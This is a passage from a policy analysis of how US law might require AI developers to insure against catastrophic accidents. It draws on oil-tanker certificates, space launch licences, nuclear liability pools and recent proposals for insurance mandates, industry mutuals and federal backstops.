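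CSIS's best answer is that an insurer relying on a verifier would have reason to reject a lenient one, because its own money would still be at stake. This argument works only for developers that buy insurance, and none of the three states requires them to.

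## Foreign oil tankers, space launches and foreign AI developers

Foreign developers can ignore the state verification programmes, but Congress has extended US rules to shipping and rocket companies across borders. The Coast Guard can keep a foreign tanker out of port until somebody has guaranteed payment for its spills, so the rule depends on the operator wanting to use the port. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require a company launching from another country to hold a licence and carry insurance, but only if the company is American.

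### The certificate a tanker needs

Suppose a Greek company wants to deliver crude oil to Houston in its Liberian-flagged tanker of 100,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's volume). The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, requires the ship to have a certificate of financial responsibility. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification*, the agency's National Pollution Funds Center issues certificates to operators that have shown they can pay for cleanup and damage up to the Act's liability limits. With a few exceptions, every vessel over 300 gross tons needs one to operate in US waters, whatever its flag. So does a vessel of any size that transfers oil from ship to ship in the exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles offshore.

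Congress lowered the threshold for tank vessels to 100 gross tons in 2010. The matching U.S. Coast Guard regulation, *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds*, took effect in January 2022. An AI threshold that took eleven years to adjust would be far out of date, because developers increase the computing power used for their largest models several-fold in a single year.

The operator must prove it can pay its maximum liability under the Act (U.S. Coast Guard, 2020). The limit for a large double-hulled tanker has been $2,500 per gross ton since 2023, so the Greek company would need to show $250 million. The Coast Guard can calculate this amount from the ship's papers without estimating the chance of a spill. An AI equivalent could use the developer's number of American users or its American revenue, which would be crude but hard to dispute.

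The company can use an insurer, a surety bond or a guarantee from another firm. It can also rely on its own finances, but the Coast Guard then counts only its assets in the United States and subtracts its worldwide debts. A wealthy shipowner with no U.S. assets therefore cannot rely on its own finances. Under the same test, neither could a foreign AI company with all its assets abroad, however large it is.

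Most foreign owners use a guarantor. People harmed by a spill can sue the guarantor directly, up to the guaranteed amount, so an American fisherman doesn't have to pursue a shipowner in Greece. The guarantor can use the shipowner's defences under the Act and can refuse to pay if the owner caused the spill through wilful misconduct. It cannot refuse because the owner stopped paying premiums or lied on the insurance form. The certificate rules, in the copy published by Lexaris, also apply to guarantors and to US agents for service of process, who accept legal papers for foreign companies.

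In 1994 the protection and indemnity clubs, the mutual associations that insure most of the world's large ships, refused to act as guarantors on these terms because they did not want third parties to sue them directly. Shipowners warned that tankers would stop coming, but specialist companies offered the guarantees and oil continued to arrive. The clubs still insured the owners, so these companies took on fairly limited extra risk. A new AI guarantor would have much less underlying insurance to limit its risk.

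An operator without a certificate risks detention, refusal of entry, seizure of the ship and daily fines, which the U.S. Coast Guard has put at up to $44,539. These threats work because the ship is worth tens of millions of dollars and must be physically present to earn anything.

The Coast Guard checks only the operator's ability to pay when it issues the certificate, since other laws cover the crew and the hull. Congress could copy this for AI without asking any agency to decide whether a model is safe, the task that makes a full licence hard to design.

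### When the owner cannot pay

After a spill, the ship's owner and operator are liable even if they were careful, unless one of a few narrow defences applies. Someone who has lost property or income normally has to ask them or the guarantor to pay first. If they don't settle within 90 days, the person can sue or claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the Coast Guard's certificate office also manages. The Fund pays valid claims and takes over the claimant's rights, and the government then tries to recover the money from the owner and the guarantor.

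The Fund also compensates people affected by a spill when investigators never identify the ship, or when the owner is bankrupt and no guarantee is left. Most of the Fund's money has come from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, which oil companies pay whether or not they have ever had a spill. Congress capped what the Fund can spend on one spill, originally at $1 billion.

In November 2004 the *Athos I*, a Cypriot-flagged tanker, struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and spilled about 264,000 gallons of crude. The Act limited the liability of its owner, Frescati Shipping, to about $45 million. Frescati spent far more than that on the cleanup, and the Fund reimbursed it for $88 million. The government then sued CITGO, the oil company that had chartered the ship and promised it a safe berth, and the Supreme Court held CITGO responsible in 2020. In 2006 Congress raised the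 limits for tankers through the Delaware River Protection Act.

The *Athos I* spill cost the Fund money because the owner's liability limit was low, even though the owner was known and solvent. The recovery from CITGO is encouraging for AI, because the foreign party's American customer had assets and a contract that a court could enforce. But the Fund would need a wider remit for AI, because it covers cleanup, property and lost income but leaves deaths and injuries to ordinary law. The chemical plants' neighbours could not use it for their most serious losses.

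### Launch licences that follow the company

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching country is liable for damage its space objects do to other countries, so Congress had a particular reason to care about damage American rockets might do abroad. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the treaties were part of the motive for the 1988 law that made launch companies carry insurance. No treaty makes a government pay for harm done by its companies' AI models, so Congress would have less reason to protect foreigners from American developers.

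The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries* requires a licence or an experimental permit for anyone launching from the United States, and for American citizens and companies organised under American law launching from anywhere else. Rocket Lab, an American company that launches mostly from New Zealand, holds FAA licences for this reason.

Foreign subsidiaries get easier treatment. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* defines a "citizen of the United States" to include a foreign company in which Americans hold the controlling interest. Such a company needs a US licence to launch from international waters unless an agreement gives another government jurisdiction. To launch inside a foreign country, it needs one only if that country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. An American parent can therefore launch without a US licence through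 a subsidiary in a country with no such agreement.

Section 50914 of the U.S. Code requires the licensee to insure against the "maximum probable loss" from claims by the public, up to $500 million, and from damage to government property, up to $100 million. If the world market offers less at reasonable cost, the lower figure applies. The policy must also protect the licensee's contractors and customers, their contractors, and the government. People on the ground can still sue any of these firms, so this is economic channelling, as at Vogtle. The firms involved in the launch must waive claims against one another and bear their own losses.

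The FAA's regulations define the maximum probable loss for the public as the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The agency can attempt this estimate because it knows the rocket's path and how many people live under it. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that the FAA had not fully assessed its probability thresholds, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the resulting recommendation was still open in June 2025. Nobody could defend a one-in-ten-million estimate for a frontier model, so an AI scheme would do better to copy the tonnage formula for oil tankers.

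For damage above the licensee's insurance, the government may pay successful claims up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. This promise is weaker than the Department of Energy's because Congress has to provide the money and the government does not pay for damage caused by the licensee's wilful misconduct. Suppose a rocket with $500 million of insurance came down on a town and did $4 billion of damage. The insurer would pay $500 million. The other $3.5 billion would fall within the federal limit, but payment would depend on a vote in Congress. The licensee, or whoever else was legally liable, would owe any damage above the limit.

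The federal promise currently expires on 30 September 2028, although the licensee's duty to insure does not. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that congressional negotiators had included the extension from 2025 in that year's defence bill, and amendment notes copied by CustomsMobile confirm that the bill became law with the new date. SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* notes that Congress has extended the promise many times since 1988. The expiry date lets Congress reconsider whether the industry still needs help, but the repeated extensions suggest that a "temporary" backstop for AI developers would also last for decades.

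The FAA can suspend or revoke a company's licence for breaking the rules, or fine the company up to $100,000 a day for each violation. In 2024 it proposed fines of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches. That is a small amount for SpaceX, so the threat to its licence matters far more.

### A foreign firm selling access

A foreign AI developer's position depends on what it needs from the United States. The table assumes that Congress has adopted something like the tanker certificate and the launch licence for AI.

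| Developer | Who could be refused entry | Who could be made to insure | Whose assets a US court could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign firm selling access in the US | The firm, through app stores, cloud companies and payment processors | The firm, with a guarantor | The guarantor's, and any the firm keeps in the US |
| Foreign firm that only publishes model weights | Nobody, once people have copies | US companies that host or run the model | Those companies' |
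| US lab that trains abroad | The lab, when it sells at home | The lab | The lab's, and its parent's if the parent gives a guarantee |

A foreign firm selling subscriptions to Americans is in much the same position as the Greek shipowner, because it wants to enter the US market and earns money by doing so. Congress could require it to name a US agent and a guarantor before it takes American customers, and people harmed by its model could then sue the guarantor.

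The European Union already requires part of this. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider of general-purpose AI models based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the European market. The representative checks the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that it withdraw a model.

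The AI Act does not require the provider or its representative to carry insurance, so the representative is a contact for regulators but not a source of compensation for victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may partly change that for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue its authorised representative. A representative appointed under the AI Act would probably be exposed to such claims and so have good reason to demand insurance from the developer. But many representatives will be small service firms, and neither law ensures that they could pay for an industrial accident.

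The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI developers liable for defective systems under federal product liability law. A foreign developer would have to designate an agent for service of process in the United States before making its system available there. Plaintiffs would then have someone to serve with a lawsuit, but the bill does not require a guarantor. It has not become law.

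Somebody would have to enforce a certificate requirement, and the Coast Guard can't seize a model as it can a ship. The most practical way to enforce it is through the companies that connect a foreign developer to its American customers. Congress took this approach with TikTok in 2024, threatening app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept serving an app under Chinese control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app. They restored it within a month, after President Trump had ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and the department had assured them they would not be penalised. The episode shows that app stores can stop new downloads almost overnight, but that this works only while the administration is willing to enforce the law.

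Banks and card networks could be another checkpoint. In 2006 Congress required them to block payments to illegal offshore gambling sites. A firm that offers its model free on its own website would avoid both app stores and payment processors, although it would gain less from American users.

Shipping also shows how an insurance requirement can exclude too much. Nearly all major oil terminals require a ship to have liability insurance before it docks. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for Iranian oil, and CSIS describes how tankers could no longer unload it and Iran's exports plummeted. If Congress required a $250 million guarantee from AI developers while specialist policies stop at $50 million, it could keep out careful foreign firms along with reckless ones. The reactor and launch rules avoid this by reducing the requirement when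 insurers won't sell enough coverage at a reasonable price, but the Oil Pollution Act has no such exception.

Congress could bar foreign developers from getting licenses, as it long did for reactors. The Atomic Energy Act bars the NRC from licensing a reactor that a foreign company owns, controls or dominates. In 2012 an NRC licensing board applied the ban to a reactor planned at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, because the French utility EDF wholly owned the applicant. The ADVANCE Act relaxed the ban in 2024 for companies from India and most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries. Refusing a license protects the public from a foreign-owned reactor by keeping it from being built, but a foreign AI model would still exist, and Americans who reached it through a private network or downloaded it would have no guarantor to sue.

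### A firm that only publishes weights

A foreign developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download may have no American customers, offices or bank accounts. Its liability for what other people build with the model is unsettled even in principle. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but it is uncertain whether anyone can hold Meta responsible. The same problem arises when an American software firm builds on a Chinese model.

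An American court might not be able to hear the case. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine had badly injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no power over the company because it had not aimed its business at New Jersey. A developer that publishes weights to the whole world could make a similar argument.

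Congress could help by creating a federal claim and giving federal courts power to hear it. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits federal courts' power over foreign defendants less strictly than it limits state courts' power. That case concerned terrorism and a law closely tied to foreign policy, so it is uncertain how far the ruling extends to ordinary accidents. Even if the plaintiffs won, the United States has no general treaty obliging foreign courts to enforce the judgment. If the developer kept all its assets in China, the neighbours of the chemical plants would probably collect nothing.

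The companies that distribute and run a foreign model are easier to regulate than its developer. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on their clouds in early 2025, soon after its release. Congress could require a cloud company to hold a certificate for every model it offers, and to supply the guarantee itself when the developer does not. Cloud companies could afford this, and they would have a reason to examine a model before listing it. They might also drop free models from small foreign developers because of the cost, which would benefit the developers of paid models.

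This still leaves the problem of software firms that download the weights and run them on their own machines. Download sites could remove the files, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded. Some proposals would make whoever releases weights strictly liable, which helps only where a court can reach the releaser. In the EU, Article 54 of the AI Act exempts open models from the requirement to appoint a representative unless they pose "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Foreign developers of the most capable open models therefore need a representative, but a European harmed by a smaller open model may have nobody to contact.

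The oil fund is a better precedent because it pays for spills from ships that nobody can find. Its money comes from a tax on oil, so it does not need a list of polluters. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a levy on advanced chips, since anyone who runs a large model needs them and only a few companies sell them. If annual sales were $200 billion, a 1 percent levy would raise $2 billion a year, enough to pay for the $4 billion accident after two years. Buyers who never run a risky model would pay the same rate as those who do, and the levy would give careless developers no added reason to be careful. But the fund may be the only source of money for someone injured by an untraceable or penniless developer.

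### A US lab that trains abroad

American developers also have reasons to work overseas. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. If a US coverage scheme applied only to models trained in the United States, a lab could escape it by renting computers in Abu Dhabi.

The launch licence avoids this mistake for companies organised in the United States. An AI law could likewise require insurance from an American developer wherever it trains its models, and enforcement would be simple because the company, its executives and most of its assets would still be in the country. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission similarly fined Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, $900,000 for launching tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the agency had refused to authorise them.

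Congress should not copy the space-launch rule for foreign subsidiaries. Under that rule, a lab could train its model through a company registered in Abu Dhabi, which would need a US licence only if the Emirates had agreed to American jurisdiction. An AI law could instead cover every company that Americans control, or require the American parent to guarantee what its subsidiaries owe, as ANI did for reactor owners.

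A lab could go further and become genuinely foreign, with a new parent company and new controlling shareholders. The launch approach would then no longer cover it, but the tanker approach still would if it sold to Americans. Together, the two rules would cover any developer that sells to Americans or keeps American owners.

The location of training matters most before a model is released. A tanker certificate applies when the ship arrives, but a model under test in Abu Dhabi could break into an American hospital's computers before its developer had sold anything. If an American company ran the test, a duty that applied to the company wherever it operated would already have required insurance. If a foreign company with no American business ran it, the hospital would have no guarantor to sue and would depend on a fund for compensation.

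## AI proposals for pooled coverage

Proposals for developers to share the cost of AI accidents mostly start from a shortage of private insurance. The largest reported AI cover is still OpenAI's $300 million, which CSIS traces to a *Financial Times* report of October 2025. Specialist policies are far smaller. Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models was $50 million in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Journal* that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

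Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance and so has a reason to stress the gap, but Anthropic also warns investors about it. In the registration statement for its planned share sale, Anthropic says the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Businesses that use AI have more cover than these limits suggest, though much of it is accidental. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry sits in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. CSIS reproduces an industry table covering 14 kinds of AI loss and eight kinds of corporate policy. The table shows cover as readily available for only 13 of the 112 combinations, but those include bodily injury and damage to physical property. The chemical company's ordinary liability policy might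 therefore pay some of the neighbours' claims, unless its insurer has added one of the new exclusions.

Developers use contracts to shift costs away from themselves. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the neighbours won a judgment against the software firm, the firm could recover almost nothing from the developer whose model it had fine-tuned.

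### Strict liability without insurance

In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill that would reverse this. The bill would make a developer strictly liable if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure (Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

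The chemical plants' neighbours could use this law if at least $1 billion of their $4 billion loss was property damage, or if enough of them were hurt. They would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. The bill exempts the software firm, the cloud company and the chemical company, and it voids contracts that would make them reimburse the developer. It also leaves negligence claims in place, so the exemption seems to apply only to the new strict liability. The neighbours could probably still sue the chemical company for letting the system act without review, a claim that legal channelling would bar.

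The bill does not guarantee that the neighbours get paid. The summary contains no insurance requirement, pool, liability cap or licence, so a developer that owed more than it had would go bankrupt, as it would today. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, the neighbours could claim the whole loss from any of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others.

A practical advantage of this approach is that the government doesn't need a list of developers. After an accident, a court can use the developer's records to determine whether the model crossed the threshold. An insurance requirement, by contrast, has to bind developers before an accident, so somebody has to know who they are.

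### A duty to insure

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes requiring every frontier developer to buy insurance for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the people and infrastructure affected. Developers would pay the premiums, and a government scheme would deal with losses too large to insure. Because the insurance is compulsory, even an overconfident developer would be subject to an outside estimate of its risk.

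Trout says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation, but he does not propose a licence. His more recent article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), sets out a narrower mandate and examines when insurance makes companies more careful than the threat of lawsuits alone. Insurance normally makes a company less careful because someone else pays. Insurers can offset this by inspecting the company, charging it more for risky behaviour or refusing to cover it. Trout argues that insurers do the most good where other pressures are weak.

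If a chatbot gives bad answers, its users can switch to a rival, so its developer has a reason to fix it. But if an AI system causes an accident at a chemical plant, the plant's neighbours can't respond that way because they aren't the developer's customers. Developers also underinvest in safety research because they bear the cost and rivals can copy the results. Trout thinks these problems distort decisions most for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, so he would apply the insurance mandate to those accidents and leave routine losses to the ordinary market.

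A broad mandate with low limits would be worse, because a developer could satisfy it with a $50 million policy for wrong refunds and similar errors, leaving third parties hardly better off. Trout wants the law to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers), that would cover only a few major developers. He argued in 2024 that a single insurer can impose strict rules without losing customers to a more lenient competitor.

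He would also bar pure captives, which are insurance companies owned by the one firm they insure. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up captives. If a developer put $500 million into one, victims would benefit because the money would be set aside, but the developer's group would still be paying its own claims. Outsiders would have no money at risk and therefore no reason to inspect the model or refuse to cover it.

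The ban would need careful drafting, because insurers call a mutual owned by several developers a "group captive", and Trout wants to allow such mutuals. A captive that bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for most of its risk would also bring in outside scrutiny. A sensible rule might set the minimum share of a loss that someone other than the developer must bear.

Trout says that he cannot offer an in-depth comparison of his approach with licensing. That comparison matters because a mandate with a single insurer could turn into a licensing system. If developers must have coverage and only one insurer sells it, that insurer decides who may operate. The NRC also lets an operator comply by showing that it has enough money of its own. A ban on captives would remove part of that alternative, so Congress would need to let a rejected developer appeal to a public agency or deposit the money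 with one.

### Insurer, industry, government

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme losses. Stetler offers this as an alternative to "predictive licensing regimes", so the government would not have to predict a model's dangers before letting developers operate.

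The middle tier would pool routine losses, whereas the nuclear pool exists for rare accidents that exhaust a $500 million policy and has never had to pay. Companies worth billions have little need to share routine losses, and a careful developer would pay for careless rivals every year. Trout's case for concentrating on catastrophes seems stronger.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) would bring in the industry's money at a point closer to where nuclear law does. The July report has 37 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Trout necessarily endorses every claim. It predicts that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. For larger losses, it describes a role for an industry mutual and a government backstop. In return for the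 backstop, the government could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

In September CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a layered backstop but wait for better data before authorising it. A national database of AI incidents would come first, because nobody can sensibly size a backstop without knowing what AI accidents cost. The layers come from the July report: private cover of roughly $500 million, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and federal money for losses beyond both. The private layer alone is larger than the cover OpenAI reportedly has.

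CSIS also wants the law to define the trigger precisely, including the kind of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to a loss of roughly $1.4 billion, and they did not settle until January 2024. Victims of an AI accident could face a similar wait if the law left the trigger vague. They would also depend on an official's willingness to certify the event, as under the SAFETY Act.

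CSIS is less clear about which precedent to follow. In its opening list of judgments, it calls for a backstop like the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), under which the government shares insurers' losses after a certified terrorist attack. In its detailed recommendation, it prefers Price-Anderson because TRIA works in practice as a subsidy. The choice also changes who has to join. TRIA's members are insurance companies, most of which already hold state licences, so Congress did not have to create a list of members. An AI version of TRIA could likewise bring in the developer's insurer without licensing the developer.

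The TRIA approach would fail if insurers refused to cover AI, because there would be no insured losses for the government to share. Congress addressed this in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover, which customers could decline. A similar rule for AI would face more resistance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges that a backstop like TRIA would have the greatest capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects for now, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and insurers to act. It also describes the membership of an AI reinsurance pool as hard to define.

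Henson's law-review article, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposes applying the Price-Anderson model far more widely, through government-backed insurance for emerging AI products with a pricing model and public oversight. Its examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving cars. Such a scheme would cover many firms that a frontier threshold leaves out, so its administrators would need to find thousands of product makers, much as the Department of Energy had to find nuclear suppliers. Existing permissions might help in these fields, since some medical software already needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, but there is no equivalent for the system in the chemical plants.

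The eight proposals' agreement that AI needs layered coverage is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Trout wrote or co-wrote four of them and now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. CSIS took its figures from the July report, and Fathom, which funded the CSIS study, employs one of the July report's authors.

### Six companies instead of 95 reactors

If Congress set the industry pool at $20 billion, which is within the range CSIS describes, six AI companies would each owe about $3.3 billion, compared with about $210 million each if 95 reactors shared the same amount.

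When a member drops out, Congress could keep the total at $20 billion and raise the other members' shares, or it could keep the shares fixed and accept a smaller total, as it does for reactors.

| | 95 reactors | Six AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a $20 billion pool | $211 million | $3.33 billion |
| Share if one member drops out and the total stays fixed | $213 million | $4 billion |
| Total if one member drops out and the shares stay fixed | $19.8 billion | $16.7 billion |
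| Total if two members drop out and the shares stay fixed | $19.6 billion | $13.3 billion |

Losing one reactor from the nuclear pool barely affects the other members or the victims. If one of six AI companies leaves its pool, either the other five each pay 20 percent more or the victims' fund shrinks by a sixth. The company that caused the accident is the most likely to fail, so a cautious legislator should plan on only five companies paying.

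Even the starting number is uncertain, because one of the six companies that signed the White House accord is Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Without Nvidia, each member's share of the same pool would start at $4 billion, and a second departure would raise it to $5 billion. A dispute over whether one company counts as a frontier developer could therefore change every other member's share by hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a dispute over a single reactor could.

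AI companies may also get into financial trouble at the same time. After a reactor accident, customers of the other utilities would still need electricity. But Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could lead businesses to stop adopting AI and investors to pull out of the whole sector. Each member would then owe the pool $3.3 billion just as its income and share price were falling. Congress could spread the payments over several years. At the pace it set for reactors, each company would pay about $520 million a year, and collection would run into a seventh year. For victims to be paid sooner, the government would have to lend the rest.

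The sums are manageable for a smaller accident. If the developer's insurance paid the first $500 million of the neighbours' $4 billion, six companies would share the remaining $3.5 billion at about $583 million each. Anthropic hopes to raise more than $100 billion from its share sale, according to Common Dreams, which would easily cover the full $3.5 billion without its rivals' help. The pool matters more to victims of a less wealthy developer, or of an accident several times larger.

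### Making rivals pay

Under equal shares, a wealthy developer that would have owed the neighbours $4 billion for an accident it caused pays only $583 million plus its insurance costs, and its competitors pay most of the rest. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* avoids this by making the other frontier companies pay only what the responsible one cannot, which he calls shared residual liability. In the chemical-plant accident, a solvent developer would pay all $4 billion and its rivals would pay nothing.

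Friedman would base each company's share on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power and revenue from AI products. He compares this to the assessments that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks. Companies that might have to pay for a rival's recklessness would have a reason to monitor it and share safety techniques. His scheme could supplement commercial insurance or a change in liability law.

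Risk-based shares create a different problem in a small group. Suppose the riskiest of six companies accounts for 40 percent of the total risk and the safest for 5 percent. If the riskiest goes bankrupt and leaves $20 billion unpaid, the other five have to cover its share as well as their own, so the safest owes $1.67 billion instead of $1 billion. The safest company is still much better off than under an equal split, but it has a strong reason to worry about its riskiest competitor. It may have few legitimate ways to act on that worry, since the competitor need not let it inspect anything and antitrust law limits what rivals can agree.

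*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual whose members would be frontier AI companies with their own money at stake. The mutual would give them a formal way to monitor one another by enforcing standards and having members review one another's incidents. It would also pool safety research. Companies could form a mutual by agreement, without waiting for Congress, but the most reckless developer could then stay out.

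Voluntary mutuals can work well. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. That insurer could spread its losses over many houses, but a mutual of six frontier developers would have too few members to do the same.

The closer model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual through which nuclear utilities insure their own plants. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects plants. Trout (2024) reports that INPO once took its ignored warnings to a utility's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

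He presents this as evidence that an industry can police itself. It also shows how much the licence helped, because the NRC could shut the utility's plant. The NRC separately requires operators to insure the cleanup of their own sites, so losing NEIL's cover is serious. An AI mutual could expel a developer, but the developer could keep training models unless the law required membership or equivalent insurance.

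David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested another way to use insurance to support a voluntary commitment. According to Hindustan Times, he said insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors over a safety issue that someone had reported internally under the White House accord. This might frighten directors into acting, but it might also discourage staff from putting problems in writing, and it would not compensate victims.

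Catastrophe bonds would not rely on rivals to pay. Investors put money into a separate fund for a high return, but lose some or all of that money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that the expected loss might be 2 percent a year and that investors would want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk. Developers would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

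That fund would cover at most an eighth of the neighbours' loss, but the money would already be there, so victims could collect even if every developer went bankrupt. The expected-loss figure is a guess, and a large AI disaster would probably also hit technology shares, so investors would demand a higher return. AI Frontiers mentions that regulators could make minimum bond cover a condition of a licence, which addresses enforcement more directly than most of the other proposals do.

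### Whether a limit on liability is a subsidy

If a law caps what developers owe, someone else bears the loss above the cap. Critics call this a subsidy, because the developer keeps the profit from a dangerous activity without paying its full cost. Trout replies that bankruptcy already sets a cap. The strength of that reply depends on how much money the developer has.

Suppose the scheme provides $20.5 billion, with $500 million from insurance and $20 billion from the industry pool, and caps liability at that total. A developer then causes a $100 billion accident. If victims could have collected $10 billion from the developer without the scheme, they get $10.5 billion more with it. If they could have collected $30 billion, the cap costs them $9.5 billion, which is a subsidy from them to the developer.

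Trout wanted a cap well above what developers could pay but saw little use in one much above $200 billion, and those two positions have become harder to reconcile. In October, Common Dreams, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Anthropic might go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, ten times a $200 billion cap. Victims could not collect that market value in cash, and it would collapse after a disaster. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, mostly on terms it cannot cancel, and suppliers would compete with victims for what was left. Even so, a $200 billion cap may no longer exceed what the largest developers could pay.

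A different defence from Trout and colleagues is that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net profit. The profit shows only that no accident has yet exhausted the private cover at a time when the government would have had to pay, just as a homeowner's insurer makes a profit in a year without fires. The stronger argument is that the government would probably compensate victims anyway, so it does better to agree its price beforehand and require safety measures in return.

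The subsidy would be easier to defend if the cap rose with the developer's assets, or if it applied only to the rivals' contributions. Friedman's scheme takes the second approach, because the company that caused the harm remains liable for everything it can pay. Rivals would still need a limit on their shares, or one developer's bankruptcy could bankrupt the others.

### Sceptics of AI insurance

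Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI developers safer. Their 2025 study, which CSIS discusses at length, examines cyber insurance. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked customers shallow questions about security, and reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. The market grew but did little to improve security.

CSIS replies that cyber insurers could not see inside their customers' systems and never pooled their data properly, and that AI policy can provide both access and pooled data from the start. Trout's single insurer would also remove the price competition. These corrections are sensible, but evaluating a frontier model may be harder than checking a company's security. CSIS itself cites a June 2026 analysis in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models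 because developers restrict access and public tests are outdated. If so, a monopoly insurer could demand safety measures but might not know which ones to demand. The classified test results that Trout and colleagues want governments to share would help, but only with the dangers governments test for.

Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. The resulting claims record would make it easier to set prices even if insurance never became a good way to regulate AI.

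Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey make nearly the opposite objection. In May 2026 they argued that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. New products partly support their view. In June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and coverage limits for the new AI products are low.

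CSIS answers that better data and standards would simply speed up the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect, and that a federal backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. The second claim is too generous, because developers and their lenders would benefit from the government's promise from the first day, and might take more risk as a result, even if the Treasury never paid anything.

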